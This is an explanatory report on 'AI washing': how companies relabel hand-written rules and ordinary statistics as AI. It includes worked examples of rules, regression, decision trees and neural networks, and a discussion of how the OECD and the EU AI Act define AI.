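# AI hype and the relabelling of ordinary statistical software as artificial intelligence

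## What is AI washing?

AI washing means overstating how much artificial intelligence (AI) a product or company uses, or what kind. The term covers anything from false statements to investors to exaggerated descriptions on packaging. One form is relabelling, in which a company renames an existing program AI without changing how it works, even though it runs on hand-written rules or ordinary statistics. Whether this deceives anyone depends partly on what people take "AI" to mean, which varies.

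A product from the business-software company Salesforce illustrates how much the label "AI" can leave unspecified. In September 2018, Salesforce announced that its marketing tool, Pardot, now came with "AI-powered campaign insights and behavior scoring" (Salesforce, 2018). VentureBeat described the scoring feature as identifying the people most likely to become paying customers from how they responded to a company's website and emails. A marketing manager could reasonably have pictured a system that had learned from thousands of past sales which behaviour tends to come before a purchase.

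The version that launched in spring 2019 used weights chosen by Salesforce's specialists, not learned from past sales. Ramanujam described the calculation on the company's engineering blog in *Machine Learning Driven Sales and Marketing for Everyone with Einstein Behavior Scoring*. The program counted each prospect's actions over the past year, such as opening an email, clicking a link in it or submitting a form, and worked out rates, such as the share of emails the person opened. The specialists gave clicks more weight than opens and decided how fast each weight should fade, so one click today might equal five clicks from nine months ago. The program multiplied every value by its weight, added up the results and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 100.

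Salesforce did more than relabel existing software. Pardot's older score added points by rule and never fell, so a prospect who had been active many months ago could look as promising as one who was active this week. The 2019 score fixed that. Salesforce later added models that learn from past sales, using large sets of decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions chosen from data. Those models need at least six months of a customer's history and at least twenty prospects who became sales opportunities, and the company kept the hand-weighted formula in production alongside them. One product name therefore covered both a formula tuned by experts and models trained on data, and a customer could not tell from the name which had produced a given score.

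### Where the term comes from

The term "AI washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which dates from the 1980s and means claiming environmental virtues that a product or firm lacks. Its earliest known use is in a press release of 18 July 2017 from the technology research firm Gartner. Gartner (2017) counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI vendors or said they used AI. It compared the practice to greenwashing and complained that many vendors were "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately". The term appeared as interest in AI was growing. In January 2016 "artificial intelligence" was not among the hundred most common searches on Gartner's website, but by May 2017 it ranked seventh.

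Journalists picked up the phrase within days. In Axios' *Many firms are "AI washing" claims of intelligent products*, Kriti Sharma, who ran the AI team at the accounting-software company Sage, said that much of what vendors called AI "is just automation that you are doing". BigDATAwire's *Now Trending* (2017) made the broader complaint that AI had become the default name for nearly every kind of data analysis.

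The version of the idea now quoted most came two years later, in Axios' November 2019 article *The dangers of "AI washing"*, about products that run on "simple statistics — or hidden people". Frank Chen, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios that investors now had to separate useful machine learning from "a marketing gloss over linear regressions or a big team in the Philippines". (A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, chosen to fit past data, and adds the results.) The article also offered a test: if "data analytics" can replace "AI" in the marketing copy, the company is probably not using AI. The test is handy for judging the copy but poor for judging the product, since a careless copywriter can describe a sophisticated system in words that would suit a spreadsheet.

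Some accounts credit the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, with coining the term in 2019. One of these, Quantum Zeitgeist's *What is AI washing?*, attributes it to a report by the institute but does not give the report's title. No such report has turned up, and Gartner had already used the phrase in 2017.

In December 2023, an audience member at an event run by the news site The Messenger asked Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about small companies that hype their AI products. "Don't do it," he replied, adding that companies should neither greenwash nor "AI wash" (Nelson, 2023, *SEC's Gensler talks about 'AI washing,' related financial risks*). Two months later, at Yale Law School, Gensler (2024) explained in *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* that investment firms should not say they use an AI model when they do not,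 or say they use one in a particular way and then fail to do so.

Gartner was concerned about software buyers, who could no longer tell one "AI" product from another, while Gensler was concerned about investors and the law on false statements. They also defined AI differently. For Gartner, AI meant systems that change their behaviour on the basis of data "without being explicitly programmed", which excludes a score with hand-picked weights. Gensler told his Yale audience that AI is about using maths, data and computing power to find patterns and make predictions. A plain regression easily fits that description, and the 2019 Salesforce score arguably does too. Relabelling old statistics as AI can therefore count as AI washing under one definition but not the other.

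### How well the greenwashing comparison holds

The information-technology scholar Nelly Elsayed gives the fullest treatment of the parallel in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026). Elsayed argues that both practices depend on the seller knowing what is in the product and the buyer being unable to check easily. In both, the seller also borrows prestige from something the public admires. Elsayed expects exposure of either practice to hurt honest firms as well as dishonest ones, because buyers who feel cheated once stop trusting any seller.

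Elsayed also sees a difference in how easily the claims can be checked. Auditors and certifying bodies can check environmental claims from outside, at least in principle. Checking a claim about AI takes technical skill and access to the company's internal systems, and customers, investors and regulators rarely have both. That seems right, but the lack of an agreed measure may be a bigger difference. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so two auditors who disagree about a factory's emissions are disagreeing about the same quantity. AI has no such unit, and two experts can agree completely on what the Salesforce formula does but disagree about whether to call it AI.

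### The forms it takes

People use "AI washing" for at least five things, which differ in how easy they are to prove.

Relabelling, the renaming of rules or statistics as AI, is the main subject of this report and the hardest form of AI washing to identify. DW's *AI washing* (2024) gives the imaginary example of a vacuum cleaner sold as the product of advanced AI when it merely has a sensor to stop it bumping into furniture. A real and less clear case is Babylon Health, a London start-up that promised an AI-powered "doctor in your pocket", raised $1.2 billion between 2013 and 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023. In The Week's *Babylon Health*, Hugh Harvey, a former Babylon doctor, recalls that the company's "AI algorithm" was little more than an if/then decision tree in an Excel spreadsheet. His description is often repeated, but Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, examined the company's own technical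 paper on its chatbot and described the system as "a Bayesian reasoner", meaning a program that revises the probability of each illness as the patient reports symptoms. Coiera was also "not sure if it qualifies as AI". The two descriptions may fit different versions or parts of the product, so Harvey's recollection is not enough to show that all of it was a spreadsheet.

Other companies present human labour as AI. Engineer.ai raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while, according to the 2019 Axios article, human developers overseas were secretly making the apps. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told IEEE Spectrum (2019) that companies had "even been caught" doing this. Andrew Ng, founder of the AI company Landing.ai, pointed out to Axios that many AI systems need a lot of human help early on, so relying on people is not in itself deceptive. In his view, the problem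 starts when a company misstates how much of the work the machine currently does.

A company can also claim to use AI when it has none. The SEC said that Delphia, a Toronto investment firm, told the public that its AI used clients' pooled data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but that the firm did not have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it described. Delphia settled the charges in 2024. Cases like this can be judged without defining AI, because the question is whether the firm had the capabilities it described.

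Companies also exaggerate the abilities of real AI. Babylon is an example of this too, if its engine counts as AI. In 2018 its founder, Ali Parsa, said the chatbot had scored 81 per cent on a medical exam on which human doctors averaged 72. An article in The Lancet, a medical journal, concluded that same year that there was no evidence the chatbot did better than a doctor and that it "might perform significantly worse". This criticism applies whether or not the chatbot used AI.

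Last, some people hide or deny their use of AI. In his Yale speech, Gensler mentioned lawyers whose AI-written briefs cited cases that did not exist; judges normally assume that a lawyer wrote the brief. He also mentioned the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, whose writer-director has denied online talk that AI helped to make it, and there is no reason to doubt the denial. Strictly, hiding AI is the reverse of AI washing, because it understates the technology's role, but it belongs with the other practices because it also misinforms readers or customers about who or what did the work.

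Elsayed uses three other classifications. The first pairs six kinds of AI washing with kinds of greenwashing, the second divides business practice into four categories, and the third has symbolic, technical and organisational "dimensions". The first two compare with the five forms above roughly as follows.

| Form | In Elsayed's six kinds | In Elsayed's four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or statistics renamed AI | Fictitious AI claims | Technical capability inflation |
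| People presented as AI | Overstated autonomy; omitted limitations | No clear place |
| AI claimed where there is none | Fictitious AI claims | Marketing and branding |
| Real AI with inflated abilities | Overstated capability | Technical capability inflation |
| AI use hidden or denied | None | None |

The schemes show how many things a firm can exaggerate, including some that the five forms leave out, such as partnerships announced for show and ethics pledges with no policy behind them. But they classify relabelling inconsistently. The six-part scheme treats a rules-based workflow rebranded as AI-powered as *fictitious* AI, where a company claims AI and uses none. The four-part scheme puts rule-based tools sold as advanced AI under capability *inflation*, which Elsayed describes as partly true because some machine learning is present. The first classification is correct if rules are not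 AI at all, but the second is better if they are a simple kind of AI. Elsayed does not choose between them, though the choice determines whether the seller told a falsehood or an exaggeration.

By 2026 the phrase had also come to mean executives blaming layoffs on AI when the real reasons lie elsewhere. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59 per cent admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is better received than financial trouble. This sense is unrelated to whether a product deserves to be called AI.

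### What a charge of relabelling asserts

Accusing a company of relabelling means claiming that its program does something other than what buyers will take "AI" to mean. The accuser therefore needs evidence about both the program and what buyers understood. In each of the examples so far, one kind of evidence is much stronger than the other. Salesforce's program is well documented, because one of the company's own engineers published the method, but nobody seems to have asked customers what they thought "AI-powered" meant. Babylon's phrase "doctor in your pocket" leaves little doubt about what the company wanted people to believe, but accounts of its engine conflict.

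Accusing a vendor of AI washing does not imply that its tool works badly. A weighted sum may be the right way to rank sales leads, and in the same release where it complained of AI washing, Gartner advised vendors to use the simplest approach that does the job.

An accusation of AI washing is also not evidence about how capable the strongest current AI systems are. The people who first complained of AI washing were mostly enthusiasts for the technology. Gartner predicted in the same release that AI would be in almost every new software product by 2020, and Chen invested in AI for a living. Ali Ghodsi, who ran the data company Databricks, said in 2017 that only about five companies were "truly conducting AI". He was complaining about the gap between those five and everyone else, and he assumed that the five had real AI.

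## How do the relabelled tools work?

Most of the software that companies rename "AI" uses a few long-established methods: hand-written rules, weighted sums, and trees of yes-or-no questions. Neural networks, which run today's chatbots, use much of the same arithmetic. The differences between these methods are easier to see when they all do the same job.

Suppose a phone company wants to know which customers will cancel in the next three months, so that it can offer them a discount first. It knows how many times each customer paid late in the past year and how many months ago they joined. Ana has paid late three times and joined 10 months ago. Ben has never paid late and joined 40 months ago. The company and its figures are imaginary, but the methods come from textbooks.

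### A rule

A manager who knows the business could write a rule that flags anyone with two or more late payments who joined less than 12 months ago. A programmer turns the rule into a line of code, and the program flags Ana but not Ben.

All the logic came from the manager, who chose the facts, set the cut-offs of two and 12, and required both conditions. The program needs no historical data to run, though the company would need some to find out whether the rule works. Anyone can check the rule, and a call-centre worker could tell Ana exactly why she received an offer. Commercial products chain together hundreds or thousands of such conditions, often in a "rule engine", a program that keeps the conditions apart from the rest of the code so that staff can edit them. The expert systems that companies sold as AI in the 1980s were rulebooks of this kind.

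Rules are brittle, though. Ana drops off the list the day she reaches 12 months, even if nothing else has changed, and a customer with six late payments and 13 months of history never gets onto it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard university textbook, give the example of a rule that classes a text as positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. They warn that such rules can fail as situations or data change, and that people find it hard to write rules for inputs that interact. If the phone company moved its billing date to the week before payday, late payments would jump and the rule would flag many satisfied new customers until somebody rewrote it. Modern systems still use rules, however. The textbook's main example of a trained classifier counts words from hand-written lists of positive and negative terms.

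### Linear and logistic regression

A linear model replaces the hard cut-offs with a weighted sum. Linear regression uses the sum itself to predict a quantity, such as how much Ana will spend next month. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability, which suits a yes-or-no outcome such as leaving. The phone company's version might be:

z = −2 + 0.8 × (late payments) − 0.05 × (months as a customer)

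p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first line can produce any number. The second, the sigmoid function, converts that number to one between 0 and 1. For Ana, z is −2 + 2.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which gives about a 0.48 probability of leaving. For Ben, z is −2 + 0 − 2 = −4, and the probability is about 0.02.

A person can read these weights directly. Each late payment multiplies the odds of leaving by about 2.2 (e to the power 0.8), and 16 months as a customer offset one late payment. The probability no longer changes sharply at 12 months. Ana's falls only from 0.46 after 11 months to 0.45 after 12. The company still has to choose the probability at which to offer a discount, which is a business judgement outside the formula. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would contact neither customer. If the discount is cheap and losing a customer is expensive, 0.3 makes more sense.

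The weights are fitted to past customers whose outcomes the company already knows, using a measure of error and a procedure for reducing it. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is −ln(p) for a customer who left and −ln(1 − p) for one who stayed. If Ben stayed, his loss is about 0.02. If he left, it is 4.0, because the formula gave him a very low probability of leaving. Ana's loss is between 0.6 and 0.8 either way, because her probability of 0.48 is close to even. The best weights give the lowest average loss over all the past customers.

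The procedure is gradient descent, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to getting down into a canyon by always walking in the steepest downhill direction. For logistic regression the steps are simple. For one customer at a time, each weight changes by

(learning rate) × (actual outcome − predicted probability) × (input),

where the outcome is 1 for leaving and 0 for staying, and the learning rate is a small number that the analyst picks. Start with every weight at zero, a learning rate of 0.1, and time measured in years so that the two inputs have similar ranges. Ana turns out to have left. The formula gave her 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The late-payment weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, the weight on years rises by about 0.04, and the constant rises by 0.05. Ben stayed, but the formula now gives him 0.55. The late-payment weight does not move, because Ben has no late payments, while the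 weight on years falls by about 0.18 to −0.14 and the constant returns almost to zero. After two customers the signs are already right: late payments count towards leaving and years count against it. Thousands more steps would bring the weights close to their best values. The loss surface for logistic regression has a single lowest point, so the procedure can get there from any start.

Salesforce's 2019 score used hand-picked weights but had the same form as the first line of this model. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether the weights were learned from data, and would have to ask where they came from.

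### A decision tree

A computer can also find the rules in the data. Suppose 40 of 100 past customers left. A tree-building program looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the leavers from the rest, often using a measure called Gini impurity. If a share p of a group left, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two customers drawn at random from it, with the first put back, had different outcomes. For all 100 customers, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

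Dividing the customers by whether they had two or more late payments might give two groups of 50, with 35 leavers in one and 5 in the other. Their impurities are 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and because the groups are the same size, the average is 0.30. A useless question, such as whether the surname starts with a letter from A to M, might give groups with 22 and 18 leavers and leave the average at 0.48. The program tries every input and every cut-off, keeps the question that lowers impurity most, and repeats the search inside each new group.

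The tree might next split the 50 late payers by whether they joined less than 12 months ago. If 27 of the 30 newcomers left, against 8 of the 20 others, the split reduces the impurity of that half from 0.42 to 0.30. The finished tree gives a 90 per cent chance of leaving to anyone with two or more late payments and under 12 months as a customer, which is the manager's rule derived from the data.

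The phrase "decision tree" therefore leaves it unclear how a product works. A former Babylon doctor described the company's engine as an if/then decision tree in a spreadsheet. He could have meant a chart that doctors drew or one that a program derived from patient records, though the spreadsheet makes it more likely that doctors drew it.

A decision tree that keeps splitting can end up with a separate group for nearly every customer, so that it describes past data perfectly but predicts badly. James and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, grew a tree with 12 end groups to predict baseball players' salaries. They then used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from the fitting, to decide how much of the tree to keep, and a tree with three end groups performed best. Deeper trees also need more data. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*,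 the guide to a widely used free software library, notes that each extra level doubles the number of samples needed to fill the tree. It suggests starting with a minimum of five customers per end group, so a full tree three levels deep needs at least 40 customers and one ten levels deep needs more than 5,000.

Single trees are also unstable, and two trees fitted to different halves of the same data may look quite different. Combining many trees reduces this problem. In a random forest, each tree trains on a random resample of the customers, and each split can use only a few randomly chosen inputs, so that one strong input does not sit at the top of every tree. The forest then averages the trees' results or takes a vote. Boosting builds small trees in sequence, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds in only a small fraction of each, often a hundredth or less. Salesforce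 later added large sets of trees of this kind to its scoring product. James and colleagues say that combining trees often improves accuracy dramatically, but nobody can draw several hundred trees as one diagram, so the analyst has to rely on a ranking of which inputs mattered most.

### A neural network

The building block of a neural network is a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a non-linear function. A single unit with a constant of −2, weights of 0.8 and −0.05, and the sigmoid as its function is exactly the phone company's logistic regression. Logistic regression is therefore a neural network with no hidden layer, meaning no units between the inputs and the output. The textbook's chapter on neural networks calls it "a 1-layer network", because by convention the inputs don't count as a layer.

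A hidden layer helps when inputs matter in combination. For example, the two facts about each customer might be whether they pay late and whether they have been with the company a long time. New customers who pay late might tend to leave. Long-standing customers who pay on time might also tend to leave, because they read their bills closely and shop around. New customers who pay on time and long-standing customers who pay late would stay.

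No weighted sum can reproduce a pattern in which late-paying newcomers and punctual long-standing customers leave, while punctual newcomers and late-paying long-standing customers stay. If a score above zero means "will leave", the constant must be zero or less, because it is the whole score of a punctual newcomer, whose inputs are both zero. The constant plus the late-payment weight must be above zero because late-paying newcomers leave, and the constant plus the long-standing weight must be above zero because punctual long-standing customers leave. Adding these two sums gives a positive total that includes the constant twice. Subtracting one constant cannot lower the total, and the result is the score of a late-paying long-standing customer. The formula therefore wrongly predicts that this customer will leave. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute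 this function, which logicians call "exclusive or" (XOR).

An analyst who spots the pattern can fix the regression by adding a third input that equals 1 only for customers who are both late payers and long-standing, and giving it a weight of −2. The score becomes late + long-standing − 2 × both, which is 1 for the two groups that leave and 0 for the two that stay. Jurafsky and Martin call this a feature interaction and note that designing such inputs by hand takes extensive human effort.

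A network with two hidden units can do the same without the extra input. In the chapter's example, the first hidden unit adds the two inputs, and the second adds them and subtracts 1. Both units replace any negative result with zero. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

| Customer | Late | Long-standing | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
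| Punctual newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (stays) |
| Late-paying newcomer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (leaves) |
| Punctual old customer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (leaves) |
| Late-paying old customer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (stays) |

The second hidden unit equals 1 only when both inputs do, so it is the same input that the analyst had to invent. The textbook states the weights for this example, but in practice training finds them. Backpropagation works out how much each weight, in every layer, contributed to the error, and gradient descent then adjusts them all. Unlike fitting a logistic regression, training a layered network is not guaranteed to find the lowest loss, because the loss can have many low points and training may settle in a higher one.

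Trees also have difficulty with this pattern. With 25 customers of each type, half of all customers leave, and splitting on either input produces two groups in which half still leave. Impurity stays at 0.5, so the program scores both splits as useless, even though a second round of splits would sort every customer correctly. scikit-learn lists XOR among the patterns that trees find hard to learn, and James and colleagues recommend growing a large tree and pruning it afterwards, because a split that looks worthless can lead to a very good one.

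A neural network is more complex than the phone company needs for two tidy inputs. Networks are useful for data such as recorded calls or images, where no analyst could list the useful combinations in advance, and when there are enough examples to learn them from.

### Large language models

The two-unit network has nine adjustable numbers, or parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released by Meta, has 405 billion and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in the newest draft of their textbook that the biggest models now have trillions of parameters. Most of these models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. A model of this kind produces text by computing a probability for every possible next token, choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The last step in computing the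 probabilities is a version of logistic regression with one class for every token in the vocabulary.

The models' training differs as much as their size. The phone company's models learn only from customers whose outcomes someone has recorded. A language model first learns to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text. Nobody has to label this text, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next. The model is then trained on instructions paired with good responses, then towards answers that people or other models prefer, and then on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

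A large language model can do many jobs without fresh training. Until about 2019, people usually handled a language task by labelling examples and training a classifier for that task alone, whereas the user of a large language model describes the task in words. The phone company could paste in Ana's angry emails and ask whether she sounded ready to leave. A regression cannot use the emails until somebody turns them into numbers. But unless somebody supplies the company's records, the language model has no data on which of its customers left, so any percentage it gives for Ana rests on general patterns in text. Jurafsky and Martin add that language models often make things up and may not be able to explain why they chose a category.

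A vendor that already sells a rule engine has good reasons to keep it and put a language model in front. The rule gives the same answer every time, auditors can read it, and customers have relied on it for years, but it can't hold a conversation. The two are easy to connect because a language model can generate commands as well as words. When it generates a command, the surrounding software runs the program and returns the result to the model as text. Jurafsky and Martin call a model that acts in this way an "agent". For example, when a manager types "Who might leave this month, and what should we offer them?", the model generates a command to run the old rule, the rule returns Ana's name, and the model drafts a friendly email to her.

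That product contains a real and possibly very capable AI system, but its forecast still comes from the manager's rule. It would be fair to call the product an "AI assistant", but not to sell it as "AI churn prediction", because the prediction is the one part that did not change. The wrapper can also make the product harder to understand, since the model may explain Ana's flag with a plausible reason that the rule never used. A vendor could instead give the model the company's records and have it write and run code to fit a regression or a random forest, and then the forecast would be new. Both versions could have the same chat window, so a buyer would have to ask which program produced the score.

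### What separates them

| Method | Who writes the logic | What comes from data | How far people can inspect it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | People | Nothing | Fully, while the rules are few | None to run, some to test |
| Logistic regression | People choose the inputs and the form | The weights | Each weight has a plain meaning if the inputs are few | Past customers with known outcomes |
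| Decision tree | People choose the inputs and the limits on growth | The questions, cut-offs and predictions | Fully if small, barely for a forest | Known outcomes, doubling with each level |
| Small neural network | People choose the inputs and the layers | The weights and the intermediate features | Every number is visible but few have an obvious meaning | Usually more, to learn features as well as weights |
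| Large language model | People choose the design, training text and instructions | Billions of weights or more | Partly, through specialist research | Trillions of tokens from the developer, often none from the buyer |

Hand-written rules differ in kind from the other methods because a person chooses values such as the 12-month cutoff, rather than deriving them from outcomes with a procedure the company can rerun when its customers change. Real products blur this distinction a little, since a manager who settles on 12 months after studying a chart of past departures is doing by eye what a tree-building program does by arithmetic. But it is still clear enough to be worth asking a vendor about, because the two kinds of software can look the same. A tree can be identical to a rulebook, and a regression to a formula with hand-picked weights.

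Learning intermediate features is also a difference in kind, though a narrower one than it sounds. In the example of the punctual old customers, the network and the repaired regression give the same four answers, but a person had to add the combination of inputs to the regression, while the network learned it in training. That saves little work when there are only two inputs. For a photograph with a million pixels, the job is possible only if the useful combinations are learned.

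How easy a tool is to inspect varies by degree and depends on its size as much as its method. A regression with three weights is easier to follow than a rulebook with 5,000 interacting conditions, and a tree with four end groups is easier than either. The need for data also rises by degrees, as does the number of parameters, from three in the phone company's regression to nine in the small network and hundreds of billions in a large model.

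Large language models are the awkward case, because their arithmetic differs from a small network's mostly in amount and arrangement, but they are used very differently. The phone company's nine-number network can only sort customers into leavers and stayers. Translating Ana's complaint from Portuguese would require new inputs, new data and a new network, whereas a language model could translate it on request.

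## Is a regression or a rulebook AI?

Researchers, lawmakers and customers use "AI" for different sets of programs. The phone manager's rule and the fitted regression belong to some of those sets but not others. A vendor who calls either tool AI can cite seventy years of research in support, but a buyer may still misunderstand what the tool does.

### The case that the label is fair

Rule-based programs have been called AI for longer than regressions have. For about three decades after researchers adopted the term "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s, much of the field's best-known work was on programs that followed rules people had written. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built in 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of the logic text *Principia Mathematica* by searching for chains of steps that the rules of logic allowed.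 In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections using several hundred if-then rules that came from specialists. MYCIN did not learn from data, but AI textbooks still present it as a milestone.

Regression came to AI from statistics. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, in 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets. Statisticians used it for a century and a half before computer scientists adopted it for machine learning. It meets the standard definition of learning, from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), under which a program learns if its performance at a task, by some measure, improves with experience. The phone company's logistic regression has a task (predicting who will leave), a measure (cross-entropy loss) and experience (the past customers),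 and its loss falls as it processes them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig teach linear regression and decision trees alongside neural networks in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the best-known textbook in the field. Since logistic regression is a neural network with no hidden layer, it would be odd to count neural networks as AI but exclude logistic regression as a different kind of thing.

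In November 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also adopted a broad definition: an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require the system to resemble human thought. The fitted regression easily meets it because it inferred from data on past customers how to turn Ana's record into a probability, and that probability decides whether she gets a discount.

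The manager's rule fits that wording less well, because the manager worked out how to generate the output and the program only applies the answer. If the program "infers" from Ana's late payments that she belongs on the list, then a thermostat infers that the room is cold. MYCIN fits better, since it linked many rules to reach a recommendation for a patient whose particular combination of symptoms nobody had written down in advance.

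### Why working techniques lose the name

People also tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works and they understand it, which is known as the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". (Tesler later said his original remark was about intelligence rather than AI.) The usual example is chess, which researchers treated for decades as a test of machine intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, and many people decided that chess had only needed fast calculation.

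The AI effect weakens the common accusation that a product is "just a bunch of if-statements." That description may be true, but it was also true of MYCIN, and a technique's age does not show that it never deserved to be called AI.

The argument that older techniques lost the AI label as fashions changed helps vendors of rule engines more than vendors of regression. Rule-based programs were once called AI, so a company that uses the term for a rule engine is restoring an old name. Statisticians used least squares for generations without thinking they were building intelligent machines, and it was called AI only after a younger field adopted it. Calling regression AI may be reasonable, but a vendor who sold the same regression as "statistical scoring" in 1995 cannot claim to be restoring a lost name.

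### The case that the label misleads

Calling a rulebook AI can be correct by a textbook definition, as it is for the rule-based medical program MYCIN, and still mislead buyers. Since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, many customers have met AI mainly as something that converses, or at least learns. If a vendor sells a phone company a manager's fixed rule as "AI churn prediction", the buyer will probably expect it to adjust as customers' habits change, and will have paid for an ability the product lacks.

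Experiments suggest that the choice of word affects what people believe about a system. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they varied the term for an automated decision system. The term alone changed how complex participants thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The researchers did not ask whether buyers of business software take "AI" to mean learning or language ability, so the claim that buyers now do rests more on common experience than on measurement.

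For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), P. M. Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policymakers tended to use definitions that compare systems with human thinking and behaviour. A regression fits the researchers' kind of definition but not the policymakers'.

Popular meaning is a weak test of what counts as AI because it changes. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails was an uncontroversial example of AI in 2015, and calling it AI did not become fraudulent when chatbots appeared. If the newest product always set the meaning, honest sellers of older AI would become dishonest without doing anything. That seems a good reason not to call the word "AI" false when it describes a fitted model. Vendors still have little excuse for leaving the word unexplained,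 because "a regression fitted to your own customers" is only six words longer and removes the doubt. The label is much harder to defend for a short list of hand-written conditions, which fails the OECD's test. It also misleads buyers about what is most likely to matter to them, whether the tool learns.

### How EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act applies only to an "AI system", so whether a regression or a rulebook counts as AI has legal consequences. Article 3(1), which adapts the OECD's definition, requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and has some autonomy, meaning some independence from human control. The system "may" adapt after release but need not, so a regression whose weights never change once it is on sale can still qualify. Gartner's 2017 definition required systems to change their behaviour, so it would have excluded that regression.

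An annex to the Commission's first draft, in April 2021, listed the techniques that counted as AI, including "statistical approaches", which plainly covered regression. The final Act replaced the annex with the test of inference. Recital 12, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, describes two kinds of technique that allow a system to infer: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that work from knowledge people have encoded. The same recital excludes systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An expert system fits both the inclusion and the exclusion, since it reasons from encoded knowledge and people write its rules.

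The European Commission tried to resolve such questions in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, and name four groups of software that fall outside the EU's AI Act even though they may be capable of some inference.

| Excluded group | The Commission's examples | What it would mean for the phone company |
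|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Learned shortcuts that speed up weather simulations; allocation of satellite bandwidth; "linear or logistic regression methods" | Disputed for the fitted regression |
| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | The manager's rule is out, because it is a filter |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by fixed rules | A score with hand-picked weights is probably out |
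| Simple prediction | Always forecasting the historical average price | A forecast that gives every customer the same average risk is out |

The dispute is over a sentence in which the Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate long-established ways of optimising, and gives "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples. A hurried reader could conclude that regression is not AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, rejected that reading within days. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points to a later paragraph in which the Commission separates adjustments that make a calculation run faster from adjustments to a system's "decision making models". Only the first kind is outside the Act. The ICCL argues that if an agency uses logistic regression to judge who qualifies for public benefits, the regression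 is the decision-making model and the Act applies.

The distinction makes sense in the phone company's case. Gradient descent is the optimisation method, and the regression is the model it produces. A program that guessed good starting weights, so that gradient descent finished in half the time, would be "improving mathematical optimisation". The regression that gives Ana a 0.48 chance of leaving makes a prediction about a person instead. The Act supports this reading, because it lists scoring people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, and lenders have long used logistic regression to do this. Lawmakers are unlikely to have singled out credit scoring for special care while exempting the most traditional way of doing it.

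Still, the ICCL inferred its reading from two paragraphs, and the Commission never wrote that regression counts as AI when it is used to judge people. A company's lawyers can quote the sentence that names regression. They can also quote the Commission's reason, that a system "used in consolidated manner for many years" may be doing no more than basic data processing, which would fit almost any regression.

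The ICCL's second charge is that this reasoning contradicts the Act. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Yet the Commission describes optimisation systems as having "the capacity to infer" without going beyond basic data processing. The charge is sound, because under the recital any system that can infer does more than basic data processing. In *EU's AI Act*, Shrishak (2025), a senior fellow at the ICCL, also mocked as circular the exclusion of spreadsheets "which do not incorporate AI-enabled functionalities".

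Other parts of the guidelines also conflict. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI, then excludes a chess program that works by search. That exclusion would probably rule out Deep Blue. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI but later refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. If Babylon's engine was a decision tree in a spreadsheet, it would resemble both the spreadsheets the guidelines exclude and the expert systems they include. Under the test of many years' use, a method can stop counting as AI once it becomes familiar, which amounts to making the AI effect official guidance.

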